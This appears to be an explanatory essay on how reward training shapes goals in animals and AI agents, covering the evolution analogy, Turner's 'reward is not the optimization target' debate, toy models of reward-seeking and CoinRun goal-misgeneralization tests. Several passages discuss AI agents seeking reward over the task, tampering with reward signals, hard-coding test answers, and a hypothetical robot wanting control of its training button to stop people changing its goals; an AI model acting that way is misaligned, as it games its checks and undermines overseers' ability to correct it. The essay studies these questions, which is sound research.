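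The mice licked one of two spouts for water. The spouts were loaded with water with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, or of 0.525 and 0.175, and these probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to base their choices on recent rewards. Hattori and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the task, updating their weights only between sessions of 500 trials, so any adaptation within a session had to come from the networks' activity.

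To block plasticity, the researchers gave neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex a protein that, under blue light, inhibits an enzyme that synapses need to strengthen. The protein leaves existing connections intact. In a separate experiment, they used light to silence the region's activity.

| What the researchers blocked in the orbitofrontal cortex | When | Mice | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
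| Strengthening of synapses | After every choice in 30 training sessions | 5, with 5 controls | Learned to use past rewards later than controls did |
| Strengthening of synapses | In alternate sessions, once the mice were experts | 5 | No detectable change |
| Activity | Before about 13% of choices, once the mice were experts | 6, with 5 controls | Past rewards had almost no influence on the next choice |

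The two-level account predicts this pattern. Mice needed the synaptic changes to become good at following rewards, but expert mice could apparently follow them within a session without further changes of that kind, though they still needed the region's activity. A skill such as pressing a lever in a fixed way might also survive a block on plasticity, but these mice kept adapting to new payoffs, which a fixed skill would not involve. The team also followed the same neurons over training. Some signals of value grew stronger, and the way the neurons encoded value became more stable as the mice's use of past rewards did.

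Blocking plasticity delayed learning without preventing it, so other regions or mechanisms must contribute. The inhibitor does not stop every form of plasticity, and Hattori and colleagues note that short-term changes in how synapses release neurotransmitters could still have helped the expert mice. With five animals, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. It didn't manipulate dopamine, so it supports the division between slow and fast learning more strongly than the claim that dopamine drives the slow part.

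The mice also stayed with a single task. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex for generalizing the structure of problems* (2022) comes closer to Harlow's question. Mice worked through a series of problems in which they had to poke one port to start a trial and then choose between two others. They made fewer out-of-sequence pokes across problems and kept improving long after the first, which suggests that they learned something about the structure the problems share. However, they may have used the lights on the ports as a guide while learning each new problem.

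### Other explanations of the same findings

Before the 2018 hypothesis, one common view was that the brain has two parallel systems, one in which dopamine trains habits and another in which the prefrontal cortex plans. That view explains why animals look ahead, but not why dopamine signals reflect the structure of a task or where the ability to plan comes from.

Byrnes agreed that the brain has two levels but thought the 2018 model divided them in the wrong place. He preferred to call the brain a steered optimiser. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the inner layer in his model as a learning subsystem that includes the cortex and the striatum and is guided by a separate steering subsystem. At birth the learning subsystem has almost no useful knowledge, but the genome has given it a way to learn. Byrnes doubted that training alone would produce an effective planner in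 a network, and pointed out that programmers had written the tree search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

He also disputes that dopamine has the same role throughout the brain. According to *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, it drives reinforcement learning in some regions but supervised learning in the amygdala and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex. In supervised learning, the signal indicates whether a region's single output should have been higher or lower, whereas a reward indicates only how well an action turned out. If he is right, a model with one dopamine signal and one uniform network leaves out this important distinction.

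The mouse results do not decide between these accounts, since an inborn learning algorithm could also train a network to follow recent rewards through its activity. They do count somewhat against Byrnes's claim that a person whose brain stopped updating would be like an amnesiac, unable even to hold a conversation. The expert mice could still follow recent rewards without one major form of synaptic updating in a region that the task requires. This task is much simpler than holding a conversation, but it involves the kind of fast learning that the 2018 hypothesis attributes to activity.

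In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), who include Wang and Botvinick, discuss networks trained across many tasks as models of thinking. Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024) reply with a different criticism in *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*, arguing that these models are hard to interpret and hard to prove wrong. If a network fails to match an animal, a modeller can change the training tasks until it does. They propose a model with specified parts instead, in which the medial prefrontal cortex monitors the rate of reward and triggers the release of more dopamine and norepinephrine when performance drops. Such a model also learns how to control its own learning, but a person wrote the mechanism, so an experiment can test each part. Hattori and colleagues' experiment partly answers the criticism, because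 their results could have come out the other way.

### The analogy with natural selection

In the argument from evolution, natural selection is a much slower outer loop. It favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes reach later generations, including copies carried by relatives they helped. Selection eventually produced human brains, which can plan, but people rarely plan to spread their genes. They want things such as food, status and friendship, which were correlated with having descendants in the conditions in which people evolved. Contraception now lets people pursue some of the same goals without having children.

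Hubinger and colleagues describe natural selection as a base optimiser and people as learned optimisers with their own objectives. If training an AI system on reward is similar, the system may become capable but pursue something other than reward.

One objection is that this treats evolution as a person with a purpose. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* stresses that evolution has no goals, but accepts that the argument doesn't need it to have any. The repaired argument treats evolution as a loss function, the number that training reduces, and holds that AI systems will not want to minimise their loss because people do not want to minimise evolution's. This wording is better, but the conclusion now depends on whether selection and training resemble each other in the ways that affect goals.

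### Learning within a lifetime as the comparison

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that they do not. He compares training with what happens during one life:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that people write to train and run an agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

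This table omits natural selection because engineers play the same role in reinforcement learning. They write the learning algorithm and the reward, just as selection shaped the genome that sets up a brain's learning and innate rewards.

Byrnes's main reason is that the genome contains less than a gigabyte of data, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. He accepted a reader's point that the number of synapses does not determine how much information they store, but he still thinks that people learn almost everything they know after birth. The genome can therefore make sugar rewarding, but it can't contain a plan for finding a bakery. Gradient descent does not have this limit, because it changes the weights that hold the agent's knowledge and habits and so can shape the policy itself.

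This shows that the usual statement that people don't pursue fitness is ambiguous, because a person's goals can differ from fitness for two reasons. First, selection gave people innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar, that only stand in for fitness. Someone who drinks a diet cola for its sweetness is following an innate reward that no longer tracks nutrition. Second, people learn goals from those rewards, and the goals may differ from the rewards. For example, someone may turn down a drug, despite the large reward it offers, because they fear addiction.

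The cola case resembles an agent trained on a reward that differs from its designer's score, as in the optimal reward problem. Only the drug case resembles a trained agent whose goals differ from the reward that trained it. Either gap could explain why people use contraception, so evidence from evolution can't show directly how often agents fail to adopt their training reward as a goal. The relation between people's innate rewards and their adult goals is a closer match for that question.

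Some people also use the analogy to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system in training suddenly becomes far more capable, as humans did over a short period of evolutionary time. They expect training to create an inner process that improves much faster than gradient descent can improve the system. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Genes do not carry what an animal has learned, so most of that learning was lost when the animal died. Culture let people keep and build on each other's discoveries. Gradient descent keeps what it learns in the weights from the start, so there is no similar loss for a later breakthrough to remove.

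A partial exception is that what a language model learns from its input is lost unless someone saves it. A better way to save and share these lessons could speed up progress, somewhat as culture did. But that would be a change in how people build and run the systems, and it needn't happen suddenly during training.

### The case for the analogy

Defenders of the analogy say that Byrnes's table leaves out what training now produces. One commenter on *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could learn a task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had programmed that ability. On this view, the training algorithm corresponds to natural selection and the trained network to the brain, because the network itself learns. Another commenter compared the way training can turn some layers of a network into a vision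 system and others into a language system with the way evolution shaped the regions of the brain.

Byrnes doubted that training would produce a general learner in this way. The more a network already knows, the less it gains from learning, so it is hard to reward learning without simply rewarding knowledge. Evolution avoided the problem because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Later experiments have shown that training can avoid it too, by using facts that change from task to task, such as where the mines are in MineSweeper. The network can't know these facts in advance and has to find them out. Language models trained across several attempts at such games got better at finding things out, but only over a few attempts, which is still far from building up an understanding of a new field.

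Byrnes also returned to the argument that an outer loop gets very few updates if it has to wait for slow learners. He thought these might be enough to choose a few settings but not to design a new algorithm. As a counterexample, a commenter cited the evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues, which rediscovered temporal-difference learning. Byrnes answered that the search had supplied at most 104 bits of information within thousands of lines of human-written code, and that its designers had made sure temporal-difference learning was among the options.

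DiscoRL is a harder case for Byrnes, because its outer loop found a competitive learning rule without waiting for each agent's lifetime to end. People still designed the agents' architecture and the form of the rule, but an automated search can evidently find much more of a learning algorithm than he expected in 2021.

A looser form of the analogy doesn't depend on how much the outer loop designs. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern describes many systems as having a slow outer measure, such as death, bankruptcy or reproduction, and a fast inner one that may be misguided. A company's managers can follow a bad sales target for years, but bankruptcy eventually limits the damage. The key factor is how quickly the slow measure corrects the fast one. Human surroundings have changed much faster than natural selection can respond. An AI developer who keeps training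 a system could correct it within days, while a system with frozen weights would get no correction.

### Which comparison fits which training

The disagreement shrinks when we ask about particular kinds of training, because biological learning happens on at least three timescales: selection over generations, synaptic change over a lifetime, and brain activity from moment to moment.

| Kind of training | Closest biological process | Main difference |
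|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning of a policy, such as an agent for one Atari game | Synaptic learning within a lifetime | The agent often starts with fewer useful biases than an animal |
| Training across many tasks, then learning with fixed weights, as in RL² | Slow synaptic learning, then fast learning through activity | An animal's synapses never freeze completely |
| An outer loop that designs the learning rule or the reward, as in DiscoRL | Natural selection, then learning within a lifetime | Engineers still write much of the inner learner |

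Training a language model with reward belongs mainly in the first row, because the updates change the same weights that produce the model's behaviour. It also fits the second row if the training spans several attempts at each task. The analogy with selection works best for methods in the third row, where it is nearly literal, as in the simulated creatures that inherited their reward networks. But people most often apply it to systems trained in other ways.

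RL² can also be compared to evolution, since its outer loop builds a learner from random weights. But the two outer loops differ in how much they can store. A network's weights can hold both a way of learning and a large amount of knowledge, including knowledge of what training rewards, whereas a genome cannot hold much knowledge. The fact that people are not born wanting fitness is therefore little evidence about what goals training could put into weights.

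### What one species can show

Human beings show that a process that selects for one measure can produce a capable planner with other aims. They are a counterexample to the claim that an optimised system must adopt the measure that shaped it.

They are much weaker evidence of how often such processes would produce planners with different goals. Suppose we treat every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. One case then raises our estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, just as one head would for a coin of unknown bias. Even this is generous, because we didn't pick the case at random but looked at the species that is able to ask the question.

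Evidence from other species does not help much. Byrnes discusses the point that humans are just one of the many organisms evolution has produced, and that bacteria and trees arguably make up more of life. Bacteria don't want to maximise their fitness either, but they have no concept of fitness, and people also lacked the concept for nearly all of history. A language model's training data may include descriptions of how developers train such models, so the model could form a goal that refers to training, whereas our ancestors could not have formed the goal of maximising fitness. But people have known about genes and natural selection for generations, and few have adopted fitness as a goal. Having the concept doesn't seem to be enough when a person learns it after their other goals have formed.

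Comparing training with a human lifetime offers many more cases, because billions of people have learned goals from broadly similar innate rewards. Their goals vary a great deal, which suggests that a reward system does not determine by itself what a learner will want. But because all these people share nearly the same inborn way of learning, we can use them to study how goals vary with experience, and can learn very little from them about a learner that works by gradient descent.

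## Arguments about how reward produces goals

Researchers disagree about what goals artificial agents will develop when trained with reward. Some expect capable agents to seek reward itself. Others expect them to seek things that accompanied reward in training, such as a clean room for a cleaning robot. The two kinds of agent would behave differently if they could get reward without doing the task.

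### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued for the second view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. This definition is about choices, so a reward optimiser doesn't have to search internally or represent reward.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update. Just before the press, the robot's network was recognising rubbish and guiding its arm towards the bin, and neither has to involve the button. The update makes the robot more likely to act that way in similar situations. Turner argues that even if the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training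 has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish and not a tendency to seek updates.

Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but withdrew that wording in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. The corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A gradient step changes whichever weights would have made the action more likely, and some of them may have had little to do with why the robot acted.

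The theorems that seem to support the opposite view guarantee that certain algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent explores far more thoroughly than any real agent could. Turner points out that people don't have to travel across the world to take a drug just because it would be extremely rewarding.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for putting rubbish in the bin and would earn 10 for pressing the button itself, but it presses the button in only one episode in 10,000. The exact policy gradient averages over everything the robot might do, so it makes pressing the button more likely, but a real training run includes only what the robot does. In 1,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that it never presses the button, in which case every update strengthens other behaviour.

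If the robot does press the button early in training, the reward will strengthen button-pressing. Turner accepts this and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it. He expects a robot that cares about clearing rubbish to refuse to press it then, because it can foresee that pressing would make it stop clearing rubbish. This assumes that the robot has goals, plans ahead and understands its own training, none of which follows from the update rule. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that such a robot might still want to control the button to stop people from changing its goals.

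Turner also thinks designers should treat a reward function as a schedule for strengthening behaviour, though they often treat it as a statement of how good each outcome is. The experiments on optimal rewards support this, since an agent sometimes got more meals when it was also rewarded for drinking.

### Selection favours more than one motive

A common reply to Turner is that training selects agents that get high reward, so it will produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing people who want to maximise it. In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Mikulik had already distinguished systems that training has optimised for something from systems that are themselves optimising for it.

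Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, training favours a robot that wants rubbish in the bin just as strongly as one that wants reward.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) develops a form of the selection argument that avoids this objection. It considers which motivations would lead an AI to behave in ways that earn high reward in training. One candidate is wanting reward. Another is a collection of narrower habits and motives, each suited to some situations, as Turner proposes. A third is an almost arbitrary long-term goal, if doing well in training would help the AI achieve it later. All three fit the same training behaviour, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that they can lead to radically different outcomes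 once people start using the AI. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

Wanting reward can mean several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take similar motivations seriously, and that these carry different risks. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes an agent that wants reward in the current episode from one that wants it for a larger "self", such as every model that shares its weights. Suppose an agent can earn 1 now, or earn 0.5 now and raise the reward of each of ten other copies by 0.2. The first kind of agent takes the 1, while the second prefers the other option because it is worth 2.5 in total. The two behave alike if training never offers such a choice.

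Selection therefore leaves several motives possible, and which one an agent develops may depend on its initial inclinations. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the final solution can depend on the strategies a model tries first.

### Agents that plan for predicted reward

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and the later PPO. These methods change how likely an agent is to take each action without learning to predict its consequences. A model-based agent learns to make such predictions, uses them to estimate how much reward each plan would bring, and chooses the plan with the highest estimate.

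Gwern has argued that reward is clearly the target for agents of the second kind. His main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its network estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win, and its search uses those estimates to look ahead. With enough search, errors in the estimates stop mattering. Such programs will sacrifice pieces or territory if that makes a win more likely, even though capturing pieces was usually associated with winning in training. Turner replied that AlphaZero's search relies mostly on learned estimates, so the whole system might still aim at something only correlated with reward.

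Gwern's argument is convincing for board games, where the rules are fixed and a long enough search reaches the final score. It is weaker for the cleaning robot, which has to learn from experience what earns reward. In training, reward always followed both rubbish in the bin and a press of the button, so the robot's estimate of reward could depend on either. The robot will plan to clear rubbish or to get the button pressed, depending on which one its estimate uses. An agent that plans in this way pursues its own estimate of reward, which may not match the real reward in a new situation.

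Gwern also argues that model-free training can produce a model-based agent. His example is a recurrent network trained with REINFORCE on a slot machine. If the levers swap, the network changes levers after about five losses, even though its weights are fixed. In his view, the network contains an inner algorithm that has a model of the machine and optimises reward, although REINFORCE has none.

Switching levers doesn't show this, and Gwern notes that one line of code that counts recent rewards could replace the network. But his general point holds, because the Sokoban agent learned to plan through model-free training. So even if Turner's argument applies only to model-free training, such training may produce agents that plan.

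### An inner loop that receives its reward

*Utility ≠ Reward* argues that a policy cannot pursue the reward function because it normally chooses each action without access to the reward. The argument doesn't apply to RL² and similar agents, which receive the last reward as an input at every step. It is also too strong for agents that never see their reward, because an agent only needs to be able to represent something to pursue it. People, for example, plan for what will happen to their families after they die, which they will never observe.

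An inner loop that receives reward can use it in at least three ways. For example, a delivery robot might be trained in many cities, where customers in some want parcels at the front door and customers in others want them at the back. Its reward is the rating it gets after each delivery, and it soon learns to use the door that people in that city prefer. The robot may be treating ratings as evidence about what customers want, following a rule to repeat whatever came before a high rating, or planning to get high ratings. All three would produce the same deliveries in training, just as following the light and following the payout produced the same choices on the two-arm machine.

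Someone could tell them apart by installing a machine that gives the robot a top rating whenever it presses a key.

| How the robot uses ratings | After it has pressed the key once by chance | When it has only read what the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence about what customers want | Goes back to deliveries | Makes deliveries |
| Repeats whatever came before a high rating | Keeps pressing | Makes deliveries |
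| Plans to get high ratings | Keeps pressing | Goes to the machine |

Only the third robot goes to the machine without having tried it. The test assumes the robot can understand a description of the machine. It also assumes that a robot that uses ratings as evidence can tell that these ratings don't come from customers. A robot that can't tell may keep pressing the key because it mistakenly believes customers want it to.

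In the eleven-armed bandit experiment, the reward from one arm identified the best arm, so a network could benefit from using reward as evidence. The network was still collecting reward overall, so the experiment doesn't show whether reward was its goal or it was following a learned routine.

### Success metrics and target states

Part of the disagreement arises because the word "goal" has two meanings. It can mean a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, or a success metric, which measures how valuable a state is. For a person who likes ice cream, eating some is a target state, and the reward signal this causes in the brain provides the success metric. People who draw this distinction can accept Turner's claim that agents don't usually pursue reward as such. They still hold that learning optimises reward, and that agents acquire their target states through this process.

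The difference matters most for agents that keep learning. If a manufacturer changes the recipe and the ice cream becomes unpleasant, a person who tries it a few times will stop wanting it. An agent with frozen weights might keep seeking the ice cream indefinitely, unless it has an inner loop that responds to the change. So to predict what a frozen agent without an inner loop will do, we need to know its target states. For an agent that keeps learning, we also need to know the success metric, which can give it new targets.

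Continued learning also complicates the selection account. One reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that if an AI keeps learning after people start using it, selection continues too. Anyone predicting its motives then has to specify when the prediction applies.

Some who draw the distinction also argue that a continual learner must treat reward as something to optimise. It has to choose between pursuing its current targets and finding out whether something else is more rewarding, and they say it can only make this choice with a common measure of value. But the one-line rule for the two-arm machine makes the choice without representing the value of exploring. The argument is more persuasive for animals, because neuroscientists have found brain signals that seem to represent the value of different options on a common scale.

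### Rewards that mix means with ends

A success metric can also fail to capture what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies rewards in which steps towards an end are mistaken for the end itself. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly infers that she enjoys them will cook her more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

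Let r be the true reward, and let V be the value of a state, meaning the reward to expect from there onwards relative to the long-run average. Marklund and colleagues consider a faulty reward that blends the two:

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

β is the degree of confusion between means and ends. Adding a constant or changing the scale of the faulty reward makes no difference, because neither affects which policy is best.

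They then describe an environment with three states. The agent waits in the first state, where it gets no reward. If it tries to move on, it has a small probability of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or go to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the first state.

Suppose that the goal pays 100 and an attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1% of the time. Going round the whole cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The intermediate state is unpleasant but very valuable, because the goal is one step away. Its value is about 97 higher than that of waiting, and the goal's is about 99 higher. A reward that includes just 3% of these values gives a very different ranking:

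| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step with 3% value mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1.94 |
| Keep going round to the goal | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An agent that maximises the faulty reward stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible policy by the true reward. In this example, this policy becomes optimal for the faulty reward when β is just above 2%. Visits to the goal are rare because each one leads to a long wait, while the agent can collect the faulty reward of the intermediate state at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough.

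Such rewards can come from a standard way of training AI on human judgements. People compare short pieces of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains their choices. This method assumes that people judge each piece by the total reward within it. If they also consider where each piece leads, the algorithm counts some of the expected future reward as present reward. When each piece is a single step and people judge in this way, the learned reward equals the value function, apart from a constant.

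In an earlier experiment, an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Its reward was learned partly from human judgements. This reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. A bonus for progress, like the one in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments, avoids this problem because it gives the agent nothing for standing still.

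The theorem about small degrees of confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition is probably too strict for real environments. Their result also holds whether or not the agent wants reward. The agent on the ladder might be seeking reward, or training might just have strengthened its habit of staying at the top. Turner's argument is therefore little reassurance about a badly chosen reward.

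### What pretraining changes

Turner noted in his 2022 essay that a pretrained language model starts reinforcement learning with different computations from those of an untrained agent, and that he hadn't analysed this case. In December 2025 he concluded that this case defeats one of his arguments. He had argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training. Early on, however, an agent wouldn't know that reward exists, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. By the time it learned about reward, it would already care about other things. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may have such thoughts from the start.

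Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs try to get reward, and may then act out that stereotype. He also thinks developers could easily make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. He also still expects that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't mainly try to increase their reward signal, citing an experiment in which a model very rarely tampered with its own reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay, takes a position between Turner and his critics. He agrees that agents don't by definition want reward, but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

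Turner also objects to treating all cheating as reward optimisation. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended solution, which is specification gaming, but in his view it need not care about the reward signal. However, his 2022 definition doesn't clearly separate specification gaming from reward optimisation. Suppose a test is faulty, so that correct code would fail and hard-coded answers would pass. A model that reliably hard-codes the answers in such cases is choosing reward over the task, although it may only want the tests to pass. To find out whether it wants reward or passing tests, an experimenter would need a situation in which passing brings no reward.

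He has more recently predicted that nobody will show that standard reinforcement learning has produced a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal. The result wouldn't count if developers had told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. This prediction is easier to test than the original claim but narrower, because a system could care about reward above all else and still have no way to influence the signal.

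### A toy model of reward-seeking

If a model sometimes thinks about reward when training begins, the next question is whether training will make it do so more often. *Physics of RL* (2026) studies this with a small mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. Let p be the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, a the chance of success with it and b the chance of success without it. If a success earns 1, the expected reward is

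$$J=p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

Training adjusts three parameters, z, x and y. They determine p, a and b through the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which keeps each between 0 and 1. So p = σ(z), a = σ(x) and b = σ(y), and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z}=p(1-p)(a-b),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x}=p\,a(1-a),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y}=(1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts (p = 0.01), and succeeds in 60% of those (a = 0.6) and 40% of the rest (b = 0.4). The gradient is 0.00198 for z, which sets how often the model reasons about reward. It is 0.0024 for x, which sets the model's skill when it reasons about reward, and 0.2376 for y, which sets its ordinary skill. Training therefore puts 120 times as much gradient on ordinary skill as on reasoning about reward more often, because 99% of attempts use ordinary skill.

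If all three parameters learn at the same rate, p has risen to only about 1.003% when b catches up with a, at a success rate of about 0.6. After that, reasoning about reward is a disadvantage, and p starts to fall. So a way of thinking that would have earned more reward at the start can fail to become common because the model got better at the task without it.

Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if its initial advantage is large enough, compared with how fast ordinary skill improves, that p grows before b catches up. *Physics of RL* also finds that it can win without any initial advantage if the model improves quickly enough at getting reward this way.

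### Training in many environments

Training in many environments can reverse the outcome. Suppose that whenever the model becomes more inclined to think about reward in one environment, or better at using such thoughts, the change carries over fully to every other environment. Skill at a particular game stays in that game. With N identical environments, the pushes on z and x are then N times as large, and the push on y is the same as before. Starting from the same values, this gives:

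| Environments | Initial push on reward-seeking, compared with ordinary skill | What happens to p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/120 | Peaks at about 1.003%, then falls |
| 40 | 1/3 | Peaks at about 1.3%, then falls |
| 120 | Equal | Rises to nearly 100% |

With 120 environments, a stays ahead of b because the model practises reward-seeking in all of them. When b reaches 0.58, a is about 0.83 and p is about 4%, and p's growth is accelerating.

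While p is small, the pushes on z and x depend almost entirely on N times p, so if p starts at 0.001 instead of 0.01, reward-seeking needs about ten times as many environments to win. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship with its own settings. The number of environments needed, plotted against the initial p on logarithmic scales, forms a nearly straight line. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty and similarity.

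The number of environments matters here only because reward-seeking transfers better than ordinary skill. If ordinary skill transferred equally well, all three pushes would be N times as large, and the result would be the same as for one environment. A reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many settings and isn't reward-seeking. If a varied training programme mostly teaches such general skills, it might not favour reward-seeking.

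The model depends on several other assumptions:

- Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and a single number describes how inclined the model is to seek reward in each environment.
- Both ways of working can eventually reach perfect performance.
- Getting better at a task without reward-seeking doesn't help the model do it with reward-seeking, or the reverse. *Physics of RL* calls this unrealistic. If ordinary skill also helped the reward-seeking attempts, reward-seeking would win more easily.
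- The effects of transfer from different environments simply add up.
- Training uses all the environments at once, without moving from easy ones to hard ones.
- Reasoning about reward costs nothing. In practice it takes up part of the model's output, and some training methods penalise long outputs.

The model's reward-seeker also differs from Turner's reward optimiser. The reward-seeker habitually thinks about how to get reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. In a situation with no grader, it might ask what a good grader would want and do the task well. We therefore couldn't infer from a value of p near 100% whether the agent would choose reward without the task.

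*Physics of RL* proposes new experiments on language models to test its assumptions, because the details of existing large training runs would be too hard to disentangle. Researchers would first fine-tune a model so that it sometimes reasons about reward, and choose environments where this reasoning helps. They would train the model in each environment separately and measure how much reward-seeking and ordinary skill carry over to the others. Then they would train it on progressively larger groups of environments, to see whether reward-seeking can become dominant from a lower starting probability as the groups grow.

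## Tests of the goals that trained agents acquire

We can't tell from an agent's record in training which goal it is pursuing, because several goals may have earned the same reward. On the slot machine whose light came on with every payout, an agent following the light would have acted the same as one following the payout. A test has to change the conditions so that the possible goals lead to different actions. The agent must also still be able to act competently in the new conditions, because we can't infer its goals if it gets stuck.

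### A coin in the wrong place

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

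The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward was specified correctly, since only the coin had ever earned points. The networks had no memory, so they could not have been learning within a level. An agent can therefore acquire the wrong goal without an inner loop.

Counting coins can be misleading, because an agent that runs to the right will touch some of them by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may have come from avoiding monsters and lava, and it went past coins without seeking them out. To account for accidental touches, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin. The agents touched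 the real coin somewhat more often than that, so it may have influenced them slightly.

Agents became much better at going for the coin in the test when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels, and more variation helped further. Altering 2% of the levels added only a small incentive to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in half of the altered levels, seeking it gains an average of 5 points in each of those levels. That is 0.1 points per level across all of training, compared with 10 for an ordinary success.

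Variation helped less in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right corner went there in the test, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region near that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Working out which wrong goal

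An agent that runs past the coin might be trying to move right or to reach the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" is the better description.

The training method also used a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was present. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. An agent that used the critic's estimates to plan would have pursued a different wrong goal, despite coming from the same training run.

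In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. In the test, it could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

A further experiment rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was usually the hard part. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Marklund and colleagues studied rewards in which a means is mistaken for an end. In this experiment the reward was correct, but the agent still behaved as if keys were worth having for their own sake.

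### When a failure counts as a wrong goal

To say that an agent has a wrong goal, we need some way to distinguish this from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. In one, the agent is trying to reach some goal, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over the possible goals. In the other, it is following some rule without a goal, and p_dev(τ) is the probability averaged over such rules. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

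$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

In a small grid where any square could be the goal, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location scored 0.9999, while one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere scored 0.07. Calculating this score becomes impractical in larger environments, and the score concerns only behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimisers.

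In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal or want anything.

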